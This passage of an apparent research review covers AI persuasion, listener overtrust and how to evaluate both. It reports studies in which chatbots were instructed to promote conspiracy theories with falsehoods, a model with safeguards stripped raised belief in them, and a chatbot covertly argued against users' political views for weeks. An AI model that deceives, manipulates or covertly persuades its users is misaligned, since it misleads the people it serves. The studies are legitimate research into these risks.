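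*Just the Facts*, published in November 2026, tested the role of evidence more directly by removing one feature of the conversation at a time. In the first of its two experiments, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, and the standard version lowered their belief by 10.9 points. Without evidence or reasoned argument, the model used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. A version told to inform people rather than persuade them did as well as the standard one.

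Another version had to be as brief as possible. It used about half as many words and a third fewer claims, 17.7 instead of 26.2, and worked at least as well. At first sight this contradicts Hackenburg and colleagues. But in their study, cutting claims from 37 to 12 cost the AI 4.2 points, and the relationship was roughly logarithmic, meaning that each halving of the number of claims cost about the same. On that basis, going from 26.2 claims to 17.7 would cost

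4.2 × ln(26.2 ÷ 17.7) ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.5 points

The conspiracy experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points or so, and would probably have missed a loss of that size, so the two results are compatible. Costello and colleagues suggest that having the right evidence may matter more than having a lot of it. This is plausible in their setting, because participants had already explained why they believed the theory and the model could answer those reasons directly.

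Confident wording is the main rival explanation for a model's persuasiveness. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while a persuader argued for one of two answers, sometimes the wrong one. People chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a human, although the humans earned money for succeeding. Claude also used more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", and people complied more with persuaders who used more of them.

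Liu and colleagues divided Claude's lead of about 8 points among several features of its language, and maximizers accounted for only about 1.4 points. The estimate for the number of words was larger, at 4.8 points, but so uncertain that it could be zero. DeepSeek v3, which they tested later, used maximizers even more often than Claude but was not clearly more persuasive than the humans overall. Liu and colleagues warn that maximizers may only be a stand-in for something else about how models write.

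In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI was more persuasive than the humans even though it used fewer maximizers. It also hedged less, but adjusting for hedges, maximizers and similar words didn't reduce its advantage. The studies' different settings may explain why their results disagree. Claude wrote an average of about 70 words in each quiz chat, and someone with so little to go on may rely on how confident Claude sounds, whereas a long policy discussion gives people more to consider.

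For long conversations, the evidence favours claims over emphatic wording as the explanation for persuasion. Confidence in a broader sense could still matter, because counts of particular words miss it. "Poetry boosts memory by 27%" sounds certain but contains no maximizer or hedge, so a reply full of such sentences would score high on claims and low on emphasis. To separate the effects of claims and confidence, an experimenter would have to randomly assign listeners to confident or tentative versions of the same claims, which neither study did.

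### Is persuasion by evidence good news?

If models persuade mainly with facts, perhaps nobody should worry. Stafford argues that the finding reflects well on people, because models have no special trick for persuading them and must use evidence and arguments like everyone else. Someone persuaded in one direction will also hear from the other side, especially during an election. If models started pushing falsehoods, people would learn to distrust them and the models would lose their influence. Stafford adds that books can contain lies too, and people have coped with that for thousands of years.

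This argument assumes that listeners can tell good evidence from bad, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations they mostly couldn't. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims (R² of 0.75 instead of 0.89), which suggests that the false claims persuaded people too. Stafford discussed earlier evidence that more persuasive models tended to be less accurate, and compared this to bullshit in the philosopher's sense of talk that is indifferent to truth. He still expected distrust to correct the problem in the long run.

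There is some evidence for that kind of correction. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, some people remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They then followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. But these people already knew the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness can't check its answer against what they know, and probably won't hear from an opposing campaign either. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. People could in principle inspect 37 claims made in about 15 minutes, but hardly anyone could check them at that pace.

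The most direct test is to have models argue for falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and afterwards reported more trust in AI.

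Some other results support Stafford's optimism. Large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the conspiracy, and later corrections undid the false persuasion. Telling the model to give only accurate information also made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. So having to use true facts does restrain a persuader, as Stafford hoped. But in these experiments the restraint came from the developer or the instructions, and listeners did little to impose it. Evaluators should therefore fact-check the claims in every persuasion experiment and report their accuracy alongside the persuasive effect.

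### Listeners who did not sign up

Participants in these experiments agreed to have a conversation and were paid for it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls this persuasion on easy mode. One campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot's text messages. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and did worse than the polls predicted. The election result is weak evidence, since many other things affect elections and an advertisement is not a conversation, but the low reply rate is a real obstacle to persuading voters with chatbots.

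*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments that pay people to take part measure only acceptance. Multiplying the share of people who receive the message by its average effect on them gives a rough estimate of the effect on everyone a campaign targets. If the 1.7% of targeted voters who replied were as easy to persuade as the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the average effect across all targeted voters would be 0.017 × 12.9 points, or about 0.2 points.

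A chatbot that people already use has their attention, but it still needs the subject to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested such a chatbot with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

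Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21 points are a change in the share of people choosing an answer, so they are not comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' 12.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into a debate.

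This is the best evidence so far about ordinary use, but it doesn't show that covert argument is inherently weak. The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up the policy, while the open one could spend a whole conversation on it. A shift of 1 point, though tiny for each person, could also decide a close vote if a company had its chatbot covertly persuade all its users.

Paid experiments may be less misleading about the gap between persuasiveness and reliability than about elections. A person who asks a chatbot about a headache has chosen the topic and wants to hear the answer, much like a participant in a study. The experiments differ more from everyday use in their instructions, which tell the chatbot to win an argument. An evaluator interested in everyday advice should therefore also test the chatbot with the product's normal instructions.

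### Cheaper substitutes

Persuasion experiments are expensive because they need many people. Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each group of human persuaders to get a margin of about 1.5 points. With a quarter as many conversations, the margin would roughly double. At the £12 an hour they paid listeners, 1,000 sessions of 20 minutes would cost £4,000 for each model or prompt, before any fees.

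Researchers can save money by giving participants a single message instead of a live conversation with the model. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's belief had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to about 100%). Argyle (2025) likewise found that neither tailoring a political message nor letting people interact with the AI was much more persuasive than one generic message. Single messages are also easier to control, since every participant can read the same text. However, they can't show how a model handles objections, and they would be a poor test of a product that people talk to at length.

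Using models in place of human participants is riskier. An evaluator can ask a model to judge how persuasive a text is, or to play a listener with certain views and report how the listener's opinion changes. A judge biased toward confident prose, as the reward models described earlier are, would overestimate how persuasive confidence is. A simulated listener also won't skim, lose interest or stop reading as a person might, unless the evaluator builds in those behaviors.

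Before relying on simulated listeners, an evaluator should check whether they reproduce results already obtained with people. Their opinions should shift several points less when the AI's replies are limited to human length and speed, and much less when it argues without facts. A range of persuaders should also rank in roughly the same order of persuasiveness with simulated listeners as with real ones. Some of the comparison has to use models that played no part in tuning the simulation, because simulated listeners are meant to assess new models.

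The data for such checks is hard to get. Hackenburg and colleagues released their measurements and 24 example conversations but not the remaining transcripts. They say that the transcripts often contain personal data, and that conversations labelled with how much they changed each listener's views could help somebody train a more persuasive model. An outside evaluator will therefore usually have to run at least one experiment with people to calibrate the simulation. After that, the evaluator could reasonably use simulated listeners to narrow 20 candidate prompts to three, then test those three on real listeners.

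## Measuring how much listeners trust wrong answers

Persuasion experiments measure how much listeners' opinions change, but not whether they had good reason to change them. In the policy conversations described above, people mostly failed to notice when a persuader's claims were false. An evaluator can measure that failure directly by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers from a model and asking how likely each one is to be right.

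Overtrust is the average chance listeners give a model's answers of being right, minus the percentage that are right. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and listeners on average give its right answers an 85% chance of being right and its wrong answers an 80% chance. The average across all answers is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 80 = 83%, so overtrust is 83 − 60 = 23 percentage points.

Suppose a warning label makes everyone lower every rating by 23 points. Overtrust falls to zero, but listeners still rate wrong answers almost as highly as right ones (57% against 62%), so they still don't know which answers to check. The evaluator therefore also needs to measure listeners' discrimination, or how well their ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. This is the AUROC from the section on stated confidence, calculated from the listeners' ratings instead of the model's, and 0.5 again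 means no better than guessing.

### Designing the test

The choice of questions can make overtrust appear or disappear. If listeners give every answer an 80% chance of being right, overtrust is 25 points on questions the model gets right 55% of the time and −10 points on questions it gets right 90% of the time. Discrimination is easiest to measure on hard questions, because they produce plenty of wrong answers, but overtrust should reflect the questions people normally ask. One set of ratings can serve both purposes if the evaluator reweights right and wrong answers to match the model's accuracy on ordinary questions. With the ratings in the example above and a model that is right 90% of the time, average belief would be 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 80 = 84.5%, and overtrust would be −5.5 points. Reweighting assumes that mistakes on hard questions look much like mistakes on ordinary ones.

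Listeners should rate only how likely the answer is to be right. In the exploratory study *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators to score answers on many criteria and found that the evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-formed wrong answers pass, so short sessions are probably better.

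It also helps to vary how wrong the answers are, since one altered date is presumably harder to spot than an invented event. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested 419 participants with genuine answers, minor hallucinations and major ones, each with or without a warning about possible inaccuracies.

To separate the effect of style from that of content, an evaluator can prepare each answer in four versions: fluent and right, fluent and wrong, curt and right, curt and wrong. If fluency raises belief in right and wrong answers equally, it increases trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. McVerry reports that the Penn State researchers who studied conversational chatbots also found that verification tools can make users more sceptical. Before recommending such a tool, an evaluator should check that it makes people more sceptical of wrong answers, not of all answers.

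Belief is different from reliance, which means acting on an answer without checking it. A pharmacist may be 95% sure of a dose and still look it up, while someone settling an argument in a pub may act on 60%. Both are reasonable, because a wrong dose would do far more harm. A test of reliance therefore has to let participants check the answer by spending some time or money, and record whether they do.

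### What listeners miss

The most careful measurement of belief comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. They recruited 301 Americans and showed each of them 40 questions with a model's answers. The answers came from three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions.

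The researchers measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities, using the P(True) method for the trivia questions. Participants never saw these figures. They read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, and then estimated the chance that the answer was right. In their first experiment the models explained their answers in their usual style, and discrimination was as follows:

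| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's probabilities | AUROC of listeners' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but very little of that information reached listeners through the text. Their ratings were also badly calibrated, mainly because listeners trusted the answers too much. For GPT-3.5, listeners' expected calibration error was about 29 points, and it was practically the same whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

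Some of that overtrust comes from how the researchers picked the questions. To get a wide range of model confidence, they included many questions on which the models were unsure, so accuracy on the selected questions was only 50% to 63%. Participants had no way of knowing that up to half the answers would be wrong, and someone used to a chatbot that is usually right could reasonably have overestimated these models' accuracy. The selection doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a listener can rank answers correctly without knowing how many are wrong.

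### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write each answer in nine versions, which combined three levels of confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The versions without an explanation had about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

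Listeners responded to the wording as one would hope, believing "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and "I am somewhat sure" more than "I am not sure". But they also believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. The extra words didn't help them judge. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that is probably just chance. (Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, perhaps because the researchers varied the wording regardless of how confident the model was, which made it a misleading cue.)

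This fits the more worrying explanation for why claim density persuades people, that they take a lot of material as a sign of a strong case. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, so they would have struggled to check the reasoning. A later section discusses what happens when misled people rate answers used to train a model.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if a model said "I am not sure" only when its confidence was low, and "I am sure" only when it was high. They kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these ratings, listeners' calibration error was much lower and their discrimination was better for all three models, though their calibration was generally still worse than the model's.

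The result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation, and nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People using such a model might learn that its hedges are informative and pay more attention to them, or they might get tired of the hedges and skip them.

Matching the model's wording to its confidence helped participants judge its answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose an answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

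Not all of that agreement is overtrust. A listener who gives the model's answer a 40% chance of being right and has no idea about the other three options should still choose the model's answer. Doubt is useful when listeners can act on it, such as by searching the web or asking a colleague, but this experiment didn't let them do so. A test of whether hedging improves decisions has to let people check the model's answer.

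### Hedges in other languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), participants said whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a difficult geography question or look it up. They saw only the opening words of the reply, such as "I think it's...", so they had to judge by the wording alone. The researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, and each person did half the task in English.

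The researchers then estimated the risk of relying on a confident error. They multiplied the share of strongly worded replies that people relied on by the share of strongly worded answers that the model got wrong on a separate set of exam questions. For GPT-4o and the smallest model they tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, the results were:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
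|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly worded answers that are wrong, GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Risk, GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Strongly worded answers that are wrong, Llama | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Risk, Llama | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do. The extra hedging may not protect its users, because the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. Listeners apparently give a hedge less weight when hedging is routine in the language. An evaluation in English therefore can't establish how well a model's warnings work in other languages.

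Whether the reliance in the table is excessive depends on the model. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in English were right 89% of the time, and people relied on such wording 66% of the time. That level of reliance looks, if anything, cautious for a geography quiz. But people would rely on 79% of Llama's strongly worded answers in Japanese, though only 30% of them were right. The reliance figures don't vary by model because participants were told only that they were dealing with an AI.

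The risk figures also apply only to strongly worded answers, so they don't give the risk per question. About 42% of GPT-4o's English answers used strong wording, so about 3 answers in 100 would be strongly worded, wrong and relied on. In Japanese, at least 59% of its answers were hedged, so the equivalent figure is at most 5 in 100 and could be lower than in English. People would also rely on some hedged wrong answers, which these figures leave out.

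### Advice that is nearly always wrong

Besides believing an answer or checking it, listeners can admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do so when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always decline to answer.

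Some participants could also get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that nearly always got these questions wrong. In the first experiment they used it live, and in the others the researchers showed recorded wrong answers from it. In three experiments, some participants also had money at stake, earning 10 cents for a right answer and losing 10 cents for a wrong one. The table gives the share of questions on which people declined to answer:

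| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes with every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice appeared without being requested | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In experiments 2 to 4, with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. News coverage such as *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports this alongside the fall from 44% to 3%, but that fall comes from experiment 1b, and no single group of participants showed both changes.

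The confidence ratings in experiment 2 are perhaps the most striking result. Without AI or money at stake, people got 28% of the questions right and were 30% confident on average. With AI, they got 10% right and were 76% confident. Their average confidence was therefore 2 percentage points too high without AI and 66 points too high with it.

Having money at stake helped a little in experiment 3. People asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. But they still answered 76% of the questions wrongly, compared with 32% for people who had money at stake but no AI. That works out to an average loss over six questions of about 36 cents with AI and 3 cents without it. The stakes were small, so the experiment can't show how people would behave with their savings or their health.

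### How far that represents ordinary use

We can infer almost nothing from the 9% figure about how accurate people are when they use a chatbot in everyday life. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that rarely appear in online text because they wanted the model to fail. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same six questions, the models were often right. All three failed on the hardest question, which asked what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy.

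The fall in "I don't know" answers is better evidence about ordinary use, because participants didn't know that the advice was bad. The fall could still reflect sensible delegation to a tool they had reason to think was reliable, although Marcoccia and colleagues reject this explanation because the AI was usually wrong. Somebody whose chatbot has usually been right has a good reason to believe it about a turtle, and participants had no sign that this one was different. They never learned which of their answers were wrong, so they couldn't adjust.

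Delegating to the AI still did harm. People with AI gave fewer right answers than people without it, so some must have dropped an answer they knew or would have guessed correctly. The experiments are a fair model of what happens when a chatbot doesn't know the answer but gives one anyway. Even leading models do that on hard questions, as the hallucination rates earlier showed. How often users encounter this depends on the model and on what they ask.

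### People who learned from chatbots

Experiments that let people research real topics with ordinary chatbots have had much better results. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) begins with a survey of 2,499 British adults, taken after the July 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used one for political information. Of those, 87% considered the chatbots accurate.

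In a randomised trial with 1,147 people, participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the four topics with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, by about the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search engine users about 20.

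The chatbots were clearly useful, but the trial doesn't quite prove that they were as good as search. Doing research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 units on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. At the lower end of that range, the benefit of using a chatbot would be about a third smaller. Luettgau and colleagues note that the range extends past both ends of the band of effects they had defined in advance as negligible. To establish equivalence, the whole range would have to fall inside that band.

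Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two American experiments with similar results. People were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help to learn about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help. They learned about as much as Google users and were about as confident in what they had learned.

In a second trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to agree with whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction had a detectable effect on people's beliefs about the true and false statements. This is a little surprising given how well models can persuade. Perhaps participants wanted the facts and steered the conversation back to them, or the instructions were too weak.

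The UK's AI Security Institute concludes in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. That seems reasonable for the topics in the trial, which are widely covered in models' training data. But the trial measured what people believed at the end. It didn't record which of the chatbots' answers were wrong or how people responded to them, so it can't show whether listeners would have caught an error.

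### The same trust can help or harm

These results look contradictory, but the same willingness to believe a chatbot could produce all of them. Suppose people would get a share *b* of questions right on their own, a model gets a share *a* right, and people adopt its answer a share *r* of the time, whether or not it is right. Their accuracy with the model is then

*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments without money at stake, people got 27.5% right on their own (*b*) and 9.2% right with AI, whose own accuracy (*a*) was close to zero. That gives 9.2 = (1 − *r*) × 27.5, so *r*, the rate at which people followed the AI, was about 0.67. If they had used a model that was right 90% of the time and followed it just as often, they would have got 0.67 × 90 + 0.33 × 27.5 ≈ 69% right. Their accuracy would have gone from a third of their unaided level to two and a half times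 that level without their becoming any better at judging answers.

In this simple model, following the AI helps whenever it is right more often than the listener would be alone. The actual benefit may be larger, because people who have no answer of their own probably follow advice more often than people who do. But listeners would still adopt about two thirds of the 90% accurate model's wrong answers, and researchers who measured only average knowledge would consider the trial a success.

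The comparison group also matters. Marcoccia and colleagues compared AI users with people who had no outside help, whereas Luettgau and colleagues compared them with people using a search engine, which can also mislead. In 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots and search engines with questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically.

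The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. This is especially concerning because people see those summaries without asking for them, and in experiment 4 unrequested advice reduced "I don't know" answers as much as advice people had chosen to get. An evaluation of a search product should therefore test the summary separately from the chatbot, even if the same company makes both.

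Nobody has yet directly tested the explanation offered here, and Marcoccia and colleagues say that how mostly correct advice affects "I don't know" answers is still an open question. A good experiment would keep their questions but vary the share of correct advice, say 30%, 60% and 90%, and add a group with a search engine. Half the participants would learn after each question whether the advice was right. If they soon ignore the 30% adviser but keep listening to the 90% one, overtrust comes partly from inexperience, and feedback can reduce it. If they follow both equally, a more accurate model will still lead to fewer mistakes, but its users will be no better at noticing those that remain.

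## Combining the measurements into one test

Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right on one leaderboard and convinces people 80% of the time on another. A buyer can't work out from these two figures how often the model convinces people of something false. It could be anywhere from 10 answers in 100, if people believe every right answer, to 30, if they believe every wrong one.

Even that range holds only if both leaderboards used the same questions, settings and listeners, and usually all three differ. AA-Omniscience tests expert facts, while many persuasion experiments use policy questions, which have no answer key. The questions can matter more than the way a model explains itself. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on a census dataset and a student dataset. People's confidence tracked their accuracy better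 on the census data, and the type of explanation made no clear difference.

Scoring rules differ too. AA-Omniscience's net score gives an abstention zero points. *ConfidenceBench*, whose questions have four options, replaces a refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions, but this rule can reward refusing. A refusal's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, while a model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence averages 0.25. Refusing therefore scores better than answering with accurate confidence whenever the chance of being right is between 25% and 75%. A model that is 60% sure of an answer improves its expected *ConfidenceBench* score by refusing, but gives up an expected 0.2 points on AA-Omniscience.

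An evaluator also cannot infer listeners' calibration from the model's. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants learned to recognise blasts, a type of immature blood cell, practised with an AI's predictions and then took a test. One group practised with the AI's original probabilities, and another with adjusted probabilities that were better calibrated. Only the group that saw the original probabilities became better calibrated, though it hardly improved at telling blasts from other cells. An evaluator who chose between the two versions by the AI's calibration alone would have picked the one that did not improve participants' calibration.

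### The same questions throughout

A joint test avoids these problems by following each question from the model to the listener:

1. Choose questions with known answers, of the kind the product will get. Run the model with the product's normal instructions, mark each answer, and record its stated confidence. Repeat at several levels of stakes to test caution.
2. Take a sample of the right and wrong answers. Show listeners each question with the model's bare answer, without saying where it came from, and ask how likely it is to be right.
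3. Let the listeners read the full response or talk with the model, then ask again.
4. Have a control group give the same two ratings with an unrelated chat in between.

Each answer then has a mark for correctness, the model's confidence, and listeners' belief before and after hearing it. The evaluator can check, for example, whether listeners also doubt the wrong answers that the model was unsure of. Abstentions give listeners nothing to rate, so the evaluator needs to report their share separately.

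Listeners shouldn't learn that an AI proposed the answer until after the first rating, because knowing this can change their minds on its own. Jones and colleagues had some participants discuss a question with an AI adviser, while others saw only a line from "the LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct. The line moved confidence 20 points towards the adviser's answer, and the conversation moved it 39. An extra group that sees only the labelled answer can therefore show how much of the effect comes from the argument. The control group also matters here, because the researchers had picked the question each participant was most confident about.

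The choice of questions also affects how well listeners appear to tell true answers from false ones. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the first conversation was about a question the participant had answered very confidently. When the adviser disagreed with them, participants adopted 84% of its true answers and 57% of its false ones. The last conversation was about a question they had been unsure of, and they were no more likely to accept true answers than false ones. In the first experiment, they accepted 76% of the true answers and 82% of the false ones. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so a test made up of questions they partly know will make them look better at catching errors than they are in ordinary use.

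The evaluator also has to decide whether listeners find out which answers were right. The experiment proposed at the end of the last section would vary this, and Jones and colleagues have already done so with advisers at the two extremes. In their third experiment, an adviser was right in either all or none of four conversations, and then argued in a fifth against a correct answer that the participant had been about 95% sure of. These are the shares who gave up the correct answer:

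| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Participants learned the right answers | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Feedback protected people from the adviser with the bad record, but it also made them much more likely to follow the one with the good record when it made its first mistake. (The difference between 38% and 48% could be chance.) A test with feedback suits a programming assistant, because users soon see whether its code works, while a test without feedback suits most questions about history or health.

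A survey at the end can't replace ratings of individual answers. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants noticed that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors. On a seven-point scale, they rated the frequency of errors at 3.0 for that adviser and 4.0 for the always-wrong one, but they still followed the two equally often in the last conversation.

### When persuasion helps and when it harms

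Suppose listeners start with a 50% belief in every answer. After hearing from the model, they believe its right answers 82% and its wrong ones 78%. These numbers are invented, but the small difference between them is typical of the weak discrimination found in real listeners. The table shows the result for two models that persuade equally well but differ in accuracy:

| | 70% of answers right | 60% of answers right |
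|---|---|---|
| Average belief afterwards | 80.8% | 80.4% |
| Overtrust afterwards | 10.8 points | 20.4 points |
| Listeners' Brier score before | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Listeners' Brier score afterwards | 0.205 | 0.263 |

The Brier score here is the one used for models, with the listener's belief in place of the model's confidence. At 70% accuracy it is 0.7 × 0.18² + 0.3 × 0.78² = 0.205. Listeners end up closer to the truth than they began, even though they trust the model too much. At 60% accuracy, the same rhetoric leaves them further from the truth. The break-even accuracy *a* satisfies

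0.18² × *a* + 0.78² × (1 − *a*) = 0.25

which gives about 62%.

More convincing rhetoric raises this threshold. If listeners end at the same belief *b* whether or not the answer is right, the break-even accuracy is halfway between 50% and *b*. A model that leaves everyone 60% sure helps if it is right more than 55% of the time, but one that leaves everyone 95% sure must be right more than 72.5% of the time.

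In this example, helping listeners distinguish right answers from wrong ones would improve the Brier score more than lowering their trust in every answer. A warning that lowered every belief by 10.8 points would remove the overtrust at 70% accuracy, but would improve the score only from 0.205 to 0.194. If listeners instead kept their belief in right answers at 82% but stayed at 50% on wrong ones, the score would be 0.098.

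Real ratings vary, so the evaluator has to calculate the penalty for each rating and then average the penalties. Calculating the penalty from average ratings makes listeners look more accurate than they are. If listeners' final ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points around the averages in the example, the score would be 0.04 worse, and nearly all the benefit at 70% accuracy would disappear.

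The stakes also matter, but the Brier score penalizes a false belief about a film and one about a drug dose equally. If believing a wrong answer does three times as much harm as the score reflects, the break-even accuracy in the example rises from 62% to 83%.

The test needs many questions because the differences it has to detect are small. With 200 questions, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is just enough to show that the model's accuracy is above 62%. With about 900 questions, the margin falls to 3 points. Listeners need to rate only a sample of the answers, since the evaluator can measure accuracy on the full set and weight the sampled ratings to match. But the break-even point has its own margin of error, which depends on the number of listeners and the number of answers sampled.

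### Having the model argue both sides

A model's wrong answers tend to be on harder questions than its right ones, so the joint test can't show whether truth itself makes an answer more convincing. To find out, the evaluator has to keep the question the same and randomly assign the model to argue for the true or the false conclusion.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) covered the first three of the conspiracy experiments described earlier when it appeared in January, and a July revision added the fourth. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory. In the second, the standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered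 it by 12.9.

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for the theories, a reduction of about two thirds, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against them. Some of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was assigned to promote the theory but made no real attempt to, and often ended up arguing the opposite. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which implies a rise of roughly 8 points in the others. Evaluators should therefore report the effect both for all conversations and for only those in which the model argued the assigned side.

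The two-thirds figure also comes from comparing groups that the researchers didn't randomly assign to the second or third experiment. Participants in the third were on average about 11 years younger. The effect of arguing against the theories hardly changed, which suggests the groups were similarly persuadable. Still, a new test should randomise the accuracy instruction as well.

The quiz by Liu and colleagues, whose earlier version lists Philipp Schoenegger first, measures what people do with the persuasion. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and the persuader argued for the right or the wrong one, chosen at random for each question. The table shows how many answers people got right:

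| Persuader | Without a persuader | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 55% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 50% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 68% |

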